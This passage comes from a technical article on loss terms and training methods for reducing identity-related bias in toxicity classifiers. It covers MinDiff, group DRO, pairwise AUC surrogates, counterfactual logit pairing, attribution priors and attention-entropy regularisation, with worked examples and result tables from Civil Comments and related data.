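An earlier version of the method penalised the correlation between scores and group membership. Prost and colleagues compared this penalty with MMD on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The correlation penalty reduced the gap in false-positive rates between men and women from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. With MMD, the gap fell below 0.01 and accuracy stayed above 83%. In an unnamed production classifier, the protected group's false-positive rate was 5.22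 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, with no loss of performance on the main task.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), tested MinDiff on Civil Comments. The classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Without a penalty, its false-positive rate was 2.24 times as high for comments about Muslims, and 1.71 times as high for comments about Jewish people, as for comments about Christians. MinDiff brought the rates closer together without a significant loss of overall AUC. It also worked better than a correction added after training. The paper shows the trade-off only as curves, so the exact loss in AUC is unclear.

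MinDiff needs group labels for only some of the training comments, so it suits Civil Comments, which is only partly labelled by group. For more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) matches each group's scores to the overall distribution, which avoids comparing every pair. Some sites combine several classifiers, such as one for insults and one for identity attacks. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) found that, on Civil Comments, penalising each classifier separately performed better than penalising the combined decision at the same level of fairness.

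### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has no penalty term and no λ. It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. A group is usually a combination of label and identity mention, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group g a weight q_g. The weights add up to 1, and training updates them together with the network:

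1. Draw a batch of comments and compute the average loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g·L_g.

If two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 0.5, and η = 0.1, the weights after one step are 0.493 and 0.507. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the weights would reach 0.05 and 0.95. In practice, the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, and its weight stops growing once another group has the same loss. Group DRO ranks networks by their largest group loss, regardless of group size, so it ranks network 2 in the first table (0.40) above network 1 (0.50).

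Like fixed weights, group DRO stops helping once a network has memorised the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with BERT on MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which negations such as "never" often accompany contradictions. After long training, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with plain training and 66.4% with group DRO. With early stopping, it was 66.0% with plain training and 77.7% with group DRO, which lowered average accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.4%. Sampling all groups at the same rate gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, so adjusting the weights during training can do better than fixing them in advance.

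Small groups are easier to memorise, so their training loss understates their loss on new comments. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples, where C is a constant. With C = 2 and Vaidya's counts, this would add 0.07 for toxic comments that mention Jewish people but 0.009 for harmless comments that mention women. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

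### Results on CivilComments-WILDS

CivilComments-WILDS, one of ten benchmarks introduced in *WILDS* (2020), is the most widely used test of these methods on toxicity data. It contains about 450,000 comments with identity labels, of which 133,782 are for testing. Each of its 16 overlapping groups combines one of eight identities with one of two toxicity labels, and the main measure is worst-group accuracy.

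Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two simpler methods, one that samples all groups equally often and one that discards comments until every group is the size of the smallest. They ran group DRO with only four groups, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions any identity. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. The best method in its comparison, LEIA, needs group labels only for validation data.

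| Source | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDS* | Plain | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| | Toxic and harmless balanced | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| | Group DRO | 89.9% | 70.0% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Plain | Not reported | 61.3% |
| | Groups sampled equally | Not reported | 72.0% |
| | Groups cut to equal size | Not reported | 71.8% |
| | Group DRO | Not reported | 69.9% |
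| Jo and colleagues | Plain | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| | Group DRO | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| | LEIA | 90.9% | 72.9% |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points and lowers average accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Simple balancing does about as well. Results for the same method vary by around 2 points between training runs, and the differences between group DRO and balancing are mostly no larger than that.

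Progress since 2021 has been small. *UNMASK* (2026) raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to between 70.7% and 71.8% by retraining only its last layer. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that most methods struggle to exceed the low 70s. Some papers score the benchmark on four groups instead of 16, so their results are not comparable with those in the table.

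Much of the improvement has little to do with identity. In *WILDS*, balancing toxic and harmless comments without any identity labels produced 13.2 of the 14.0 points that group DRO gained. Balancing raises every comment's score but should not change how the comments rank. It helps because a classifier trained the standard way does worst on toxic comments, catching only 57.4% of those that mention less common religions.

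False alarm rates remain very uneven across identities. In *WILDS*, a version of group DRO with only two groups, toxic and harmless, wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless comments that mention black people, 24.0% of those that mention LGBTQ people and 7.4% of those that mention Christians. Splitting the training groups by whether a comment mentions black people slightly improved results for that identity but worsened them for some others, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people. Using 512 groups, one for every combination of the label and the eight identities, made little difference.

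*WILDS* also tested CORAL, which penalises differences between groups in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. Worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with CORAL and 66.2% with the same balanced sampling but no penalty. The tuning search selected the lowest penalty strength tested.

### Equal losses with unequal errors

Two groups can have the same loss but very different error rates. Suppose group A has ten harmless comments that all score 0.40. Group B also has ten, of which eight score 0.06 and two score 0.90. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate is 0% for group A and 20% for group B.

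If every toxic comment in both groups scores 0.70, the two groups' losses for toxic comments are also equal, so the GAP and CLA penalties are both zero. But Subgroup AUC is 1.0 for group A and only 0.8 for group B, because two of group B's ten harmless comments score higher than all its toxic ones.

Supporters of these penalties reply that the loss is a good enough proxy for error rates. Shen and colleagues argue that the average cross-entropy of toxic comments approximates −ln(recall), so equal losses imply roughly equal recall. This approximation treats a comment's score as the chance that the classifier flags it, whereas a site with a fixed threshold flags it either always or never. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) cites several experiments in which gaps in cross-entropy tracked gaps in error rates reasonably well. The tweet experiment also supports the use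 of this proxy, because CLA removed almost three quarters of the gap in error rates.

A developer can also choose a penalty closer to the intended measure. In the example, MinDiff would penalise the difference between the two groups' score distributions for harmless comments. If the measure is AUC, pairwise losses directly penalise wrongly ordered pairs of comments.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group gets worse. Suppose training can produce either network 1 from the first table, with losses of 0.20 and 0.50, or a third network with a loss of 0.55 for both groups. The third network is worse for both groups, but its gap is zero. With λ = 4, its total loss is 0.55, against 0.59 for network 1, so minimising the total loss selects the third network.

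Sometimes the gap can only be closed by raising the lower loss. If a network's only input is the identity mention, its lowest possible loss is 0.50 for comments about black people and 0.23 for comments about Christians, because their toxicity rates differ. To equalise the losses, the network would have to score every comment about Christians at about 0.37 instead of 0.06. This would not help people who write about black people. GAP's label weights remove the effect of differing toxicity rates, but comments about some groups may still be harder to classify, for example because annotators disagree about them more often.

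Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from philosophy. They object to harming one group when the harm only makes two numbers equal and isn't needed to help another group. In their view, this is rarely justified in practice and defeats the purpose of fairness methods, which is to help disadvantaged people.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained neural networks to classify photographs of celebrities, using increasingly strong gap penalties. The gap between men and women shrank, but accuracy fell for every group, including the worst-served one. They attribute this to large networks fitting the training images almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any gap in the training data for the penalty to correct. The remaining gap comes from errors on new images, and it can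 shrink simply because the classifier becomes less accurate, just as a classifier that gives random answers has no gap.

This explanation applies less to toxicity classifiers trained for only one or two passes through the data. Their training errors are still substantial, and Zietlow and colleagues accept that gap penalties can work then. GAP's results on target groups also show little levelling down, since accuracy rose for five of the seven groups. But there is no comparable breakdown for a toxicity classifier trained with GAP.

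One remedy is to report each group's results as well as the gap. Zietlow and colleagues recommend worst-group accuracy, which cannot improve unless the worst-served group does better. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates for each group instead of equal rates. A site could require, for example, that the classifier pass at least 95% of harmless comments about every group. There would then be no reason to make the classifier worse for a group already above the minimum.

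Group DRO does not reward this kind of harm, because raising the lowest loss never reduces the highest. Under it, network 1 scores better than the third network, whose largest loss is 0.55. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proves that a classifier with equal losses for all groups does worse for every group than the best minimax classifier, which minimises the largest loss and then leaves no group worse off than necessary. *What is Fair?* (2019), by Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, also proposes Pareto training instead of strict equality.

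Group DRO can put too much weight on a group whose loss is high because its labels are wrong. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in a data set of bird photographs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. They did not repeat this test on Civil Comments, where labels come from annotators' votes and some are bound to be wrong. If those errors are concentrated in comments about one group, group DRO will keep raising that group's weight and fit the network to the annotators' mistakes.

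## Loss terms that approximate ROC-AUC

Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC each measure the share of toxic–harmless pairs that a classifier puts in the right order. A network cannot be trained on this share directly, because training relies on how the loss responds to a tiny change in an output, and such a change rarely reverses the order of a pair. In the eight-comment example, lowering the harmless subgroup comment's score from 0.75 to 0.74 leaves BPSN AUC at 0.50, so the gradient is zero. BPSN AUC jumps to 0.75 only when the score drops below 0.70. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) adds that optimising the share directly often leads to NP-hard problems, for which no efficient general method is known.

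### Replacing the count with a smooth function

The usual solution is a pairwise surrogate loss, which replaces the count with a smooth function of the difference between two outputs. Let z be the network's output before its conversion to a score between 0 and 1, and let d be the toxic comment's output minus the harmless one's. A common choice is the logistic function φ(d) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is large when the pair is in the wrong order and approaches zero as d grows. The loss for BPSN AUC is then

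L_BPSN = (1/TH)·Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(zᵢ − zⱼ),

where i runs over T toxic background comments and j over H harmless subgroup comments. The loss for Subgroup AUC, L_Sub, has the same form, but its toxic comments come from the subgroup too.

In the example, the toxic background comment at 0.55 has an output of 0.20 and the harmless subgroup comment at 0.75 has an output of 1.10. The difference d is −0.90 and the loss is 1.24. The gradient is −0.71 for the toxic comment's output and +0.71 for the harmless one's. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the toxic comment's score and lowers the harmless one's. For the correctly ordered pair at 0.55 and 0.40, the loss is 0.44 and the gradients are half as large, at ±0.35. Averaged over all four pairs, L_BPSN is 0.69 and L_Sub is 0.41.

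The two losses affect the identity word differently. In a model where each word adds a fixed amount to z, a BPSN pair pushes the identity word's contribution down, because only the harmless comment mentions the identity. In a Subgroup pair, both comments contain the word, so the upward and downward pushes on its contribution cancel. The pair instead changes the contributions of the other words, which distinguish an attack from a harmless mention. In a recurrent network the pushes cancel only roughly, but L_Sub still trains this distinction more directly than an example weight or MinDiff does.

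Adding the same number to every output changes neither L_BPSN nor L_Sub, so a network trained on these losses alone would not produce usable probabilities. A developer can keep the cross-entropy L and minimise L + λ₁·L_BPSN + λ₂·L_Sub, with a similar term for BNSP AUC so that attacks on the group don't fall in the ranking.

### Choosing the function

*Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization* (2022) lists most of the functions in use. The table shows how strongly each one pushes a pair apart when their order is badly wrong (d = −3), moderately wrong (d = −0.9) or clearly right (d = 2).

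| Function | φ(d) | d = −3 | d = −0.9 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − d)² | 8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Square | (1 − d)² | 8 | 3.8 | −2 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵈ | 20.1 | 2.46 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + eᵈ) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The sigmoid is closest in shape to the original count, but it hardly corrects the worst errors. The square pulls well-separated pairs back together.

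*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the other five functions on eight image and eight text tasks. Squared hinge usually gave the highest AUC. It is the only one of the five that has zero gradient for pairs that are already well separated and a gradient proportional to the error for the rest. Plain hinge sometimes failed badly. On one sentence-pair task with the language model Qwen2.5, its AUC was 67.6%, compared with 89.8% for cross-entropy. Training with cross-entropy first and then switching to hinge raised it to 85.9%.

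The task closest to toxicity classification was detecting annoyance in comments from the GoEmotions data set. Squared hinge reached an AUC of 84.9% on this task, compared with 83.0% for cross-entropy. On six of the eight text tasks with Qwen2.5, however, squared hinge improved on cross-entropy by less than one percentage point or not at all. Chen and colleagues did not measure results by group.

### Too few pairs in a batch

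A training batch rarely contains enough comments to estimate a subgroup's AUC. By Vaidya's counts, about 3,381 comments labelled as mentioning black people are toxic, or 0.19% of the Civil Comments training set, so a random batch of 512 contains about one such comment on average.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic comments in training set | Average per batch of 512 | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|---|
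| Black | 3,381 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Gay or lesbian | 2,101 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Jewish | 790 | 0.22 | 80% |

The same batch contains about four harmless comments labelled as mentioning black people. Of its roughly 19,000 toxic–harmless pairs, fewer than four on average are Subgroup pairs for this identity. If the batch has only one toxic subgroup comment, that comment is in every Subgroup pair, so a single mislabelled comment can determine the direction of L_Sub's gradient for that step. L_BPSN is easier to estimate because the four harmless comments can be paired with about 40 toxic background comments.

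Computing the pairwise terms only on comments with identity labels raises the share of comments that are toxic and mention the group from 0.19% to 0.83%, or about four per batch. It also prevents comments that mention the group but lack identity labels from being counted as background.

### Stratified batches and stored scores

A stratified batch contains a fixed number of comments from each combination of label and group. With 16 comments from each of the four combinations, every AUC measure has 256 pairs in every batch. Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) prove in *Minimax AUC Fairness* that this kind of sampler gives the correct gradient on average.

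The drawback is that over the 3,525 batches in one pass through Civil Comments, 16 draws per batch would use each toxic comment about black people about 17 times and each one about Jewish people 71 times. A network can memorise comments repeated this often, and once it ranks all the training pairs correctly, the pairwise loss provides little further training signal.

Another remedy is to store scores from earlier batches and compare new comments with them. Collecting scores for 100 toxic comments about black people would take about 104 random batches. The oldest scores would come from an earlier state of the network, so they might no longer be accurate. The gradient would also change only the scores of the new comments.

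*MultiFair* (2025), a method for medical classification, stores only a running average of each group's approximate AUC and gives more emphasis to groups below the average. This makes the estimate of which groups have low AUC more stable, but it doesn't add new pairs of examples for computing the gradient.

### Avoiding pairs altogether

The square function makes it possible to compute the loss without forming pairs. If a stands for the outputs of the toxic comments and b for those of the harmless ones, the average of (1 − a + b)² over all pairs equals

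(1 − mean a + mean b)² + variance of a + variance of b.

For the four BPSN pairs in the example, both calculations give 1.35. The training set has about 240 billion toxic–harmless pairs, but the formula needs only two means and two variances.

*Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) turns each pairwise loss into a min–max problem, which allows training on one example at a time. Each problem adds three variables, which are updated along with the model. These variables carry information about a group from one batch to the next, although those for a rare group are still updated rarely.

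Yao and colleagues' method maximises overall AUC while keeping the difference between two chosen AUCs below a limit κ. For linear models, it provably finds a nearly optimal solution within the limit, with high probability. For neural networks, it is guaranteed to find only a point near which small changes bring little improvement, and halving the error tolerance can require 64 times as many steps. Both guarantees apply to the squared approximation, not the AUCs. Yao and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains their weaker results on bank-marketing data when κ was small. Their other tests used census and criminal-justice data.

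### Pairwise constraints on toxicity data

Few of these methods have published tests on toxicity data. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) is an exception. It uses a convolutional network and the 127,820 Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues, with comments containing the word "gay" as the subgroup. In that subgroup, 55% of comments were toxic, compared with 9% of the other comments.

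Their main method maximises overall AUC subject to the constraint that BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC differ by at most 0.01. Training alternates between updating the network, using hinge functions, and updating the constraint's weight, using the actual count of wrongly ordered pairs. The weight update can use the actual count because it needs no gradient through the network. A second method, robust optimisation, maximises the lowest of BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and overall AUC.

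| Training | Overall AUC | Gap between BPSN and BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss, no correction | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Pairwise loss with example weights | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Constraint on the gap | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Robust optimisation | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Correlation penalty | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Scores adjusted after training | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Optimising overall AUC left a large gap, so a pairwise loss does not remove identity bias unless it treats the subgroup separately. Simple weights worked about as well as the constraint. Weighting each harmless comment with "gay" about 12 times as heavily balanced the labels and reduced the gap to 0.014 without a visible loss of overall AUC. The constraint reduced the gap to 0.010. If "gay" was as rare in the test set as in the whole collection, only about 70 harmless test comments contained it, too few to make that difference meaningful.

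The experiment covers one identity word, and its constraint does not include Subgroup AUC. Every network in the table started from a pairwise loss, so the results don't show whether pairwise training is better than cross-entropy with example weights.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the results might suggest. It applies when the system picks a model at random from a set, and ensures only that the constraint nearly holds on average over that choice. It also assumes that the surrogate objective is concave in the model's parameters, which is not generally true of a convolutional network.

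A constraint on the gap can also cause levelling down, where the gap narrows because the higher AUCs fall. On simulated data with two groups, Narasimhan and colleagues constrained differences within and between groups. The lowest of the four group AUCs rose only from 0.71 to 0.74, and three of the four fell by 0.10 to 0.21. Robust optimisation raised the lowest to 0.88.

### Minimax AUC fairness

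Yang and colleagues also maximise the lowest AUC, but they include comparisons within each group. For toxicity, the four AUCs would be Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and the AUC among background comments. Their algorithm weights the four and raises the weights of those with the highest logistic loss, as group DRO does with average losses.

Overall AUC is a weighted average of the same four values. For comments that mention black people, Vaidya's counts imply these weights:

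| Measure | Share of all toxic–harmless pairs |
|---|---|
| Background AUC | 96.8% |
| BNSP AUC | 2.3% |
| BPSN AUC | 0.8% |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.02% |

A loss that approximates only overall AUC gives almost no weight to Subgroup AUC. The minimax algorithm starts with the same weights but can move nearly all the weight to Subgroup AUC if that term has the highest loss.

Yang and colleagues argue that raising the lowest group AUC does not conflict with raising overall AUC, because each group AUC is part of the average. This holds only if the other parts don't fall. With the weights above, a fall of 0.001 in background AUC would more than cancel a rise of 0.10 in BPSN AUC.

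In tests on census, bank-marketing, criminal-justice and credit-default data, but not toxicity data, the algorithm kept over 99% of the overall AUC that ordinary AUC training reached on two data sets and slightly exceeded it on the other two. Forcing all four AUCs to be equal reduced overall AUC more. The paper proves that training approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the largest group loss much. That point may not be the best solution, and the proof does not cover performance on new data.

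### Constraints at chosen thresholds

Equal AUCs do not ensure equal error rates at the threshold a site uses. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) notes that two continuous ROC curves with the same area must cross somewhere, but not necessarily at a useful threshold. Borkan and colleagues similarly proved that if the Average Equality Gap is zero, the two groups' rates are equal at some threshold, but it could be any threshold. In a lending example from Vogel and colleagues, two groups have equal AUCs, yet at a threshold of 0.85 the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other.

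Their alternative is to constrain the ROC curve at chosen points. For harmless comments, the constraint would work as follows:

1. Choose a false-positive rate α for the background, such as 5%.
2. Find the threshold that flags 5% of harmless background comments.
3. Compute the share of harmless subgroup comments above that threshold.
4. Penalise the difference from 5%, using a smooth approximation for the gradient.

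If the threshold flags 20% of harmless subgroup comments, the difference is 0.15. MinDiff penalizes differences across the whole distribution of scores, whereas this penalty applies only at the threshold the site uses.

On criminal-justice data, a constraint based on BPSN AUC made that measure almost equal for the two racial groups. People in the disadvantaged group who did not reoffend still had slightly more errors among the top 25% of scores. ROC constraints at 1/8 and 1/4 removed most of that difference with little loss of overall AUC, though the loss was more noticeable on census data. These were the paper's main tests, and neither involved toxicity.

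Vogel and colleagues prove that constraining the difference at several points also limits it between those points, as long as the scores are not too concentrated anywhere. Toxicity scores tend to cluster near zero, which weakens this guarantee.

They also bound how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The bound shrinks as the data set grows, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the rarest label-group combination's share of the data. With a share of 0.19%, 1.8 million comments, λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound on the shortfall for equal within-group AUCs exceeds 2,000. The shortfall cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative for this subgroup.

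### Wrong group labels

All these constraints require group labels, which are incomplete in Civil Comments. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly changed up to half of the group labels in census data and deepfake images. As they changed more labels, the differences between the true groups' AUCs grew, even with methods designed to prevent such differences.

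They prove that if all group AUCs are equal when computed with the noisy labels, the true group AUCs differ from overall AUC by at most γ, which measures how much the noisy pairs differ from the true ones. If a first model fills in the missing identity labels, as in Vaidya's network, and one in five of the comments it assigns to a group does not mention that group, only 64% of the Subgroup pairs consist of two correctly assigned comments, so γ could be as high as 0.36.

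Wu and colleagues therefore require the constraint to hold for every distribution of pairs within distance γ of the noisy one. This guarantees fairness for the true groups if the estimate of γ is large enough, but a large γ makes the constraint much stricter. They tested the method on tabular data and images, not on comments.

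## Loss terms that penalise reliance on identity words

Gap penalties and AUC constraints compare groups of comments. Other loss terms apply to one comment at a time and penalise the network if an identity word changes the comment's score. An identity word can have this effect even when two groups have equal results. For example, a classifier could flag 5% of harmless comments about gay people and 5% of those about straight people, yet score "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Most of these loss terms require a list of identity words but no identity labels, so they work on all 1.8 million training comments in Civil Comments.

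### Counterfactual logit pairing

Those two scores come from a convolutional network that Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained on Wikipedia comments. Their remedy, counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), swaps the identity words in a comment for others from a list and penalises any change in the network's output. The loss is

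Σ [J(x) + λ·|z(x) − z(x′)|],

where J(x) is the cross-entropy of comment x, x′ is a randomly swapped version of it, and z is the output before its conversion to a score.

In the example, z is 3.9 for the sentence about gay people and −3.9 for the one about straight people, so the penalty is 7.8λ. Training with λ = 5 brought both scores to 0.14, which removed the penalty. Cross-entropy fell from 3.91 to 0.15 for the sentence about gay people and rose from 0.02 to 0.15 for the one about straight people.

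Garg and colleagues compared CLP with two simpler methods. Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. It gave both sentences a score of 0.61, so a site that deletes comments scoring above 0.5 would delete both. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of comments to the training data, with the identity words swapped and the original labels kept. It left the scores at 0.82 and 0.11.

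The table shows results on comments from another forum. The swap gap is the average change in score when one identity word replaces another in a short harmless comment. The last two columns show the average difference in error rates between identity words.

| Training | Swap gap, listed words | Swap gap, other words | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
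| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Overall AUC on the Wikipedia test comments was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. The strong penalty halved the false-positive gap but widened the false-negative gap by more than a third. The weak penalty slightly narrowed both gaps. Neither penalty had much effect on identity words missing from the training list. Garg and colleagues did not report Subgroup, BPSN or BNSP AUC.

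### When the identity word is the insult

"That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" is not, so they should have different scores. Suppose the training data contains both, correctly labelled, and each is the other's only swap. For λ below 0.25, the CLP loss is lowest when the harmless sentence scores 2λ and the insult scores 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.05, the scores are 0.10 and 0.90. With λ = 0.25 or more, both sentences score 0.50, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

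The swapped sentence usually has no label. If the data contains only "That's so gay", the penalty pulls the score of "That's so straight" up towards the score of the original. Counterfactual augmentation goes further and labels the swapped sentence toxic. Blindness gives both sentences the same score by design.

Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those comments. This did not preserve the distinction. The swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned similar embeddings for all the listed identity words and so treated words such as "gay" and "straight" alike in every comment.

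### Attribution priors

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalise the part of a score that comes from the identity word. They measure it with integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns an uninformative input x′ into the real comment x and adds up each word's effect on the score f along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

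The attributions aᵢ of all the words add up to the difference between the comment's score and the score of the uninformative input. The loss is

J + λ·Σ aᵢ²,

where the sum covers only the identity words. Liu and Avci set λ to one million, so an attribution of just 0.001 adds 1 to the loss. The average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to zero. The score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144.

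They trained a convolutional network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments and averaged five runs. FPED and FNED again sum the error-rate gaps on template sentences.

| Training | Overall AUC | AUC, identity comments | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Weight of 10 on identity comments | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity words replaced | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
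| Attribution prior | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The attribution prior nearly eliminated both gaps on the templates. AUC on identity comments, which is like Subgroup AUC but pools all identities, rose by 0.039. Missed attacks made up 5.8% of the identity comments, compared with 5.7% under plain training. Overall AUC rose by no more than the variation between runs that Liu and Avci report, so the rise is better evidence that the method does no harm than that it helps.

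Two of the comparisons are less informative than they look. The weight of 10 applied to both toxic and harmless identity comments, so it did not change which toxicity score minimises the loss for an identity mention. Zhang and colleagues' weights, which depend on the label, removed most of the false-positive gap. Replacing identity words lowered overall AUC by 0.044 here but caused no measurable drop in Garg and colleagues' test, which also used a convolutional network and Wikipedia comments. The large drop here may therefore come from details of the set-up.

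An attribution prior handles "That's so gay" badly. It pushes the attribution of "gay" towards zero in every comment, so nearly all of the score has to come from "That's so". Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier disregards identity words even when people use them as insults. The method also slowed training from one minute to 30, or to six with a coarser approximation of the integral.

### Explanation regularisation

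An identity word can matter in some contexts without counting as evidence of abuse in general. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore penalise its average effect over many contexts. They use an algorithm called sampling and occlusion (SOC), which works as follows:

1. Replace the words around the identity word w with alternatives from a language model.
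2. Compute the output s, which is higher for text that the network considers hateful.
3. Mask w, compute s again and note the difference.
4. Repeat with other neighbouring words and average the differences to get φ(w).

The loss is J + α·Σ φ(w)², summed over the identity words in the comment.

Suppose "gay" raises the output by 3 in a quarter of the contexts, such as "That's so gay", and lowers it by 1 in the rest. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) averages these effects to 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, so there is no penalty and the network can still recognise the insult. Plain occlusion (OC), which masks the word only in the original comment, would add 9α to the loss for "That's so gay", where α is the weight of the penalty. With SOC, the network still needs labelled examples of the insult to learn the distinction.

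Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested for false alarms on New York Times articles that contain identity words, assuming the articles were harmless. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. All scores are percentages.

| Training | F1, Gab | Recall, Gab | News articles passed | F1, Stormfront | News articles passed |
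|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| OC, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| SOC, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

On Gab, deleting identity words and the stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms about equally, but deletion lowered recall by 6.7 points while SOC raised it by 2.6. Single runs varied by several points, so the small differences in F1 are uncertain.

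A replication by Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, supports only some of these results. It also found that SOC improved the network trained on Gab, raising F1 from 60.1% to 64.2% and the share of news articles passed from 70.5% to 74.6%. For the network trained on Stormfront, however, the share passed fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. Neither paper reports ROC-AUC.

### Entropy-based attention regularisation

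The penalties described so far apply only to listed identity words. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* needs no list, because it penalises heavy reliance on any single word. In BERT, every layer builds a new representation of each word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the comment. If aᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in the mixture for word i, the entropy of these weights is

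Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·ln(aᵢⱼ).

For a four-word comment, the entropy is 1.39 if all the weights are equal and 0.59 if one word has a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. The loss is J − α·ΣH, where ΣH is the sum of each layer's average entropy. Training therefore favours representations that draw on more of the comment.

The actual effect on the loss is smaller because the method averages the weights over BERT's attention heads, which compute such mixtures in parallel, and then applies a softmax, which makes the weights more equal. In the example, the softmax raises the entropy of the uneven weights to 1.31, so evening them out lowers the loss by only 0.07α per layer instead of 0.80α.

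The paper tests bias on template sentences. BPSN and BNSP AUC were the same to two decimals, so the table gives them together.

| Data | Training | Subgroup AUC | BPSN and BNSP AUC | F1, ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous tweets | Plain BERT | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| | SOC | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | SOC, "woman" and "women" unlisted | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| | Attention entropy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
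| Hateful tweets | Plain BERT | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| | SOC | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| | Attention entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

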